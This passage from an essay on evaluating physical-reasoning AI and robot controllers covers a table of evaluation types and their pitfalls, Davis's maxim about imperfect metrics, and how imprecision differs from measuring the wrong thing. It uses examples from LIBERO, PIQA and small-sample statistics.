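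| Altered situations | Single variants or whole sets | Answer key, grader or simulator | One model response or simulated attempt | Remembered answers; changes of only one kind |
| Work with planners | Whether the plan reaches the goal | Simulator or plan checker | Seconds to minutes of computing | Physical knowledge that people wrote into the planner; failure to recognize impossible tasks |
| Work with design tools | Requirements met | Simulator or checking program | From one model response to millions of tokens | Simulator exploits; missing requirements; luck over many attempts |
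| Robot guidance | Success, progress or which robot did better | A person watching, or a trained model | A few minutes with a robot and usually a person | Repeated movements from training; unusually easy conditions |

### The right problem with an imperfect metric

Davis answered most worries about scoring with his maxim that it is better to work on the right problem with an imperfect metric than on the wrong problem with a perfect one. He had less need for precise scores in 2005, when he knew of no comparable project to measure his against and expected to work with at most one graduate student. Today, many teams publish scores on the same benchmarks and claim that their system is better than the others. Other laboratories need to be able to reproduce the results behind these claims.

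The maxim is sound advice for choosing a research problem. Watching a robot fetch butter would be a better test than an exam even if exam scores were perfectly reliable, and the faulty physics benchmarks show that they often aren't. But a metric can be imperfect because it is imprecise or because it measures the wrong thing, and Davis didn't separate the two. A ten-trial robot test is imprecise. More trials would improve it, and until then readers can see from the wide interval that they shouldn't rely on it. LIBERO appears to test the right problem, and it is precise, since a score near 97% over 2,000 attempts has a sampling error of less than one percentage point. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues showed that a controller could earn such a score largely by repeating movements from its training, and running more trials wouldn't fix that.

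Reproducibility doesn't protect against this. Anyone can rerun PIQA without its questions and get nearly the same score again. Reproducibility is still necessary for comparing systems, and much of it takes few resources, even for the messiest of Davis's tasks. A small laboratory can write down the criterion before it starts, publish the numbers of successes and trials instead of only a percentage, and ask someone from another group to mark the recordings.

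The number of trials is the main burden. Abuelsamen proposes a standard test for robot hands in which comparing two controllers on three tasks would take 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, not counting repairs. Nobody has run this test yet, and requiring it of every paper would push small groups back towards simulation or exam questions.

Small tests can detect large effects. In the butter test, the six models failed to notice an absent person in all 30 attempts. If we treat the models as one group, the Wilson upper limit on their success rate is about 11%.
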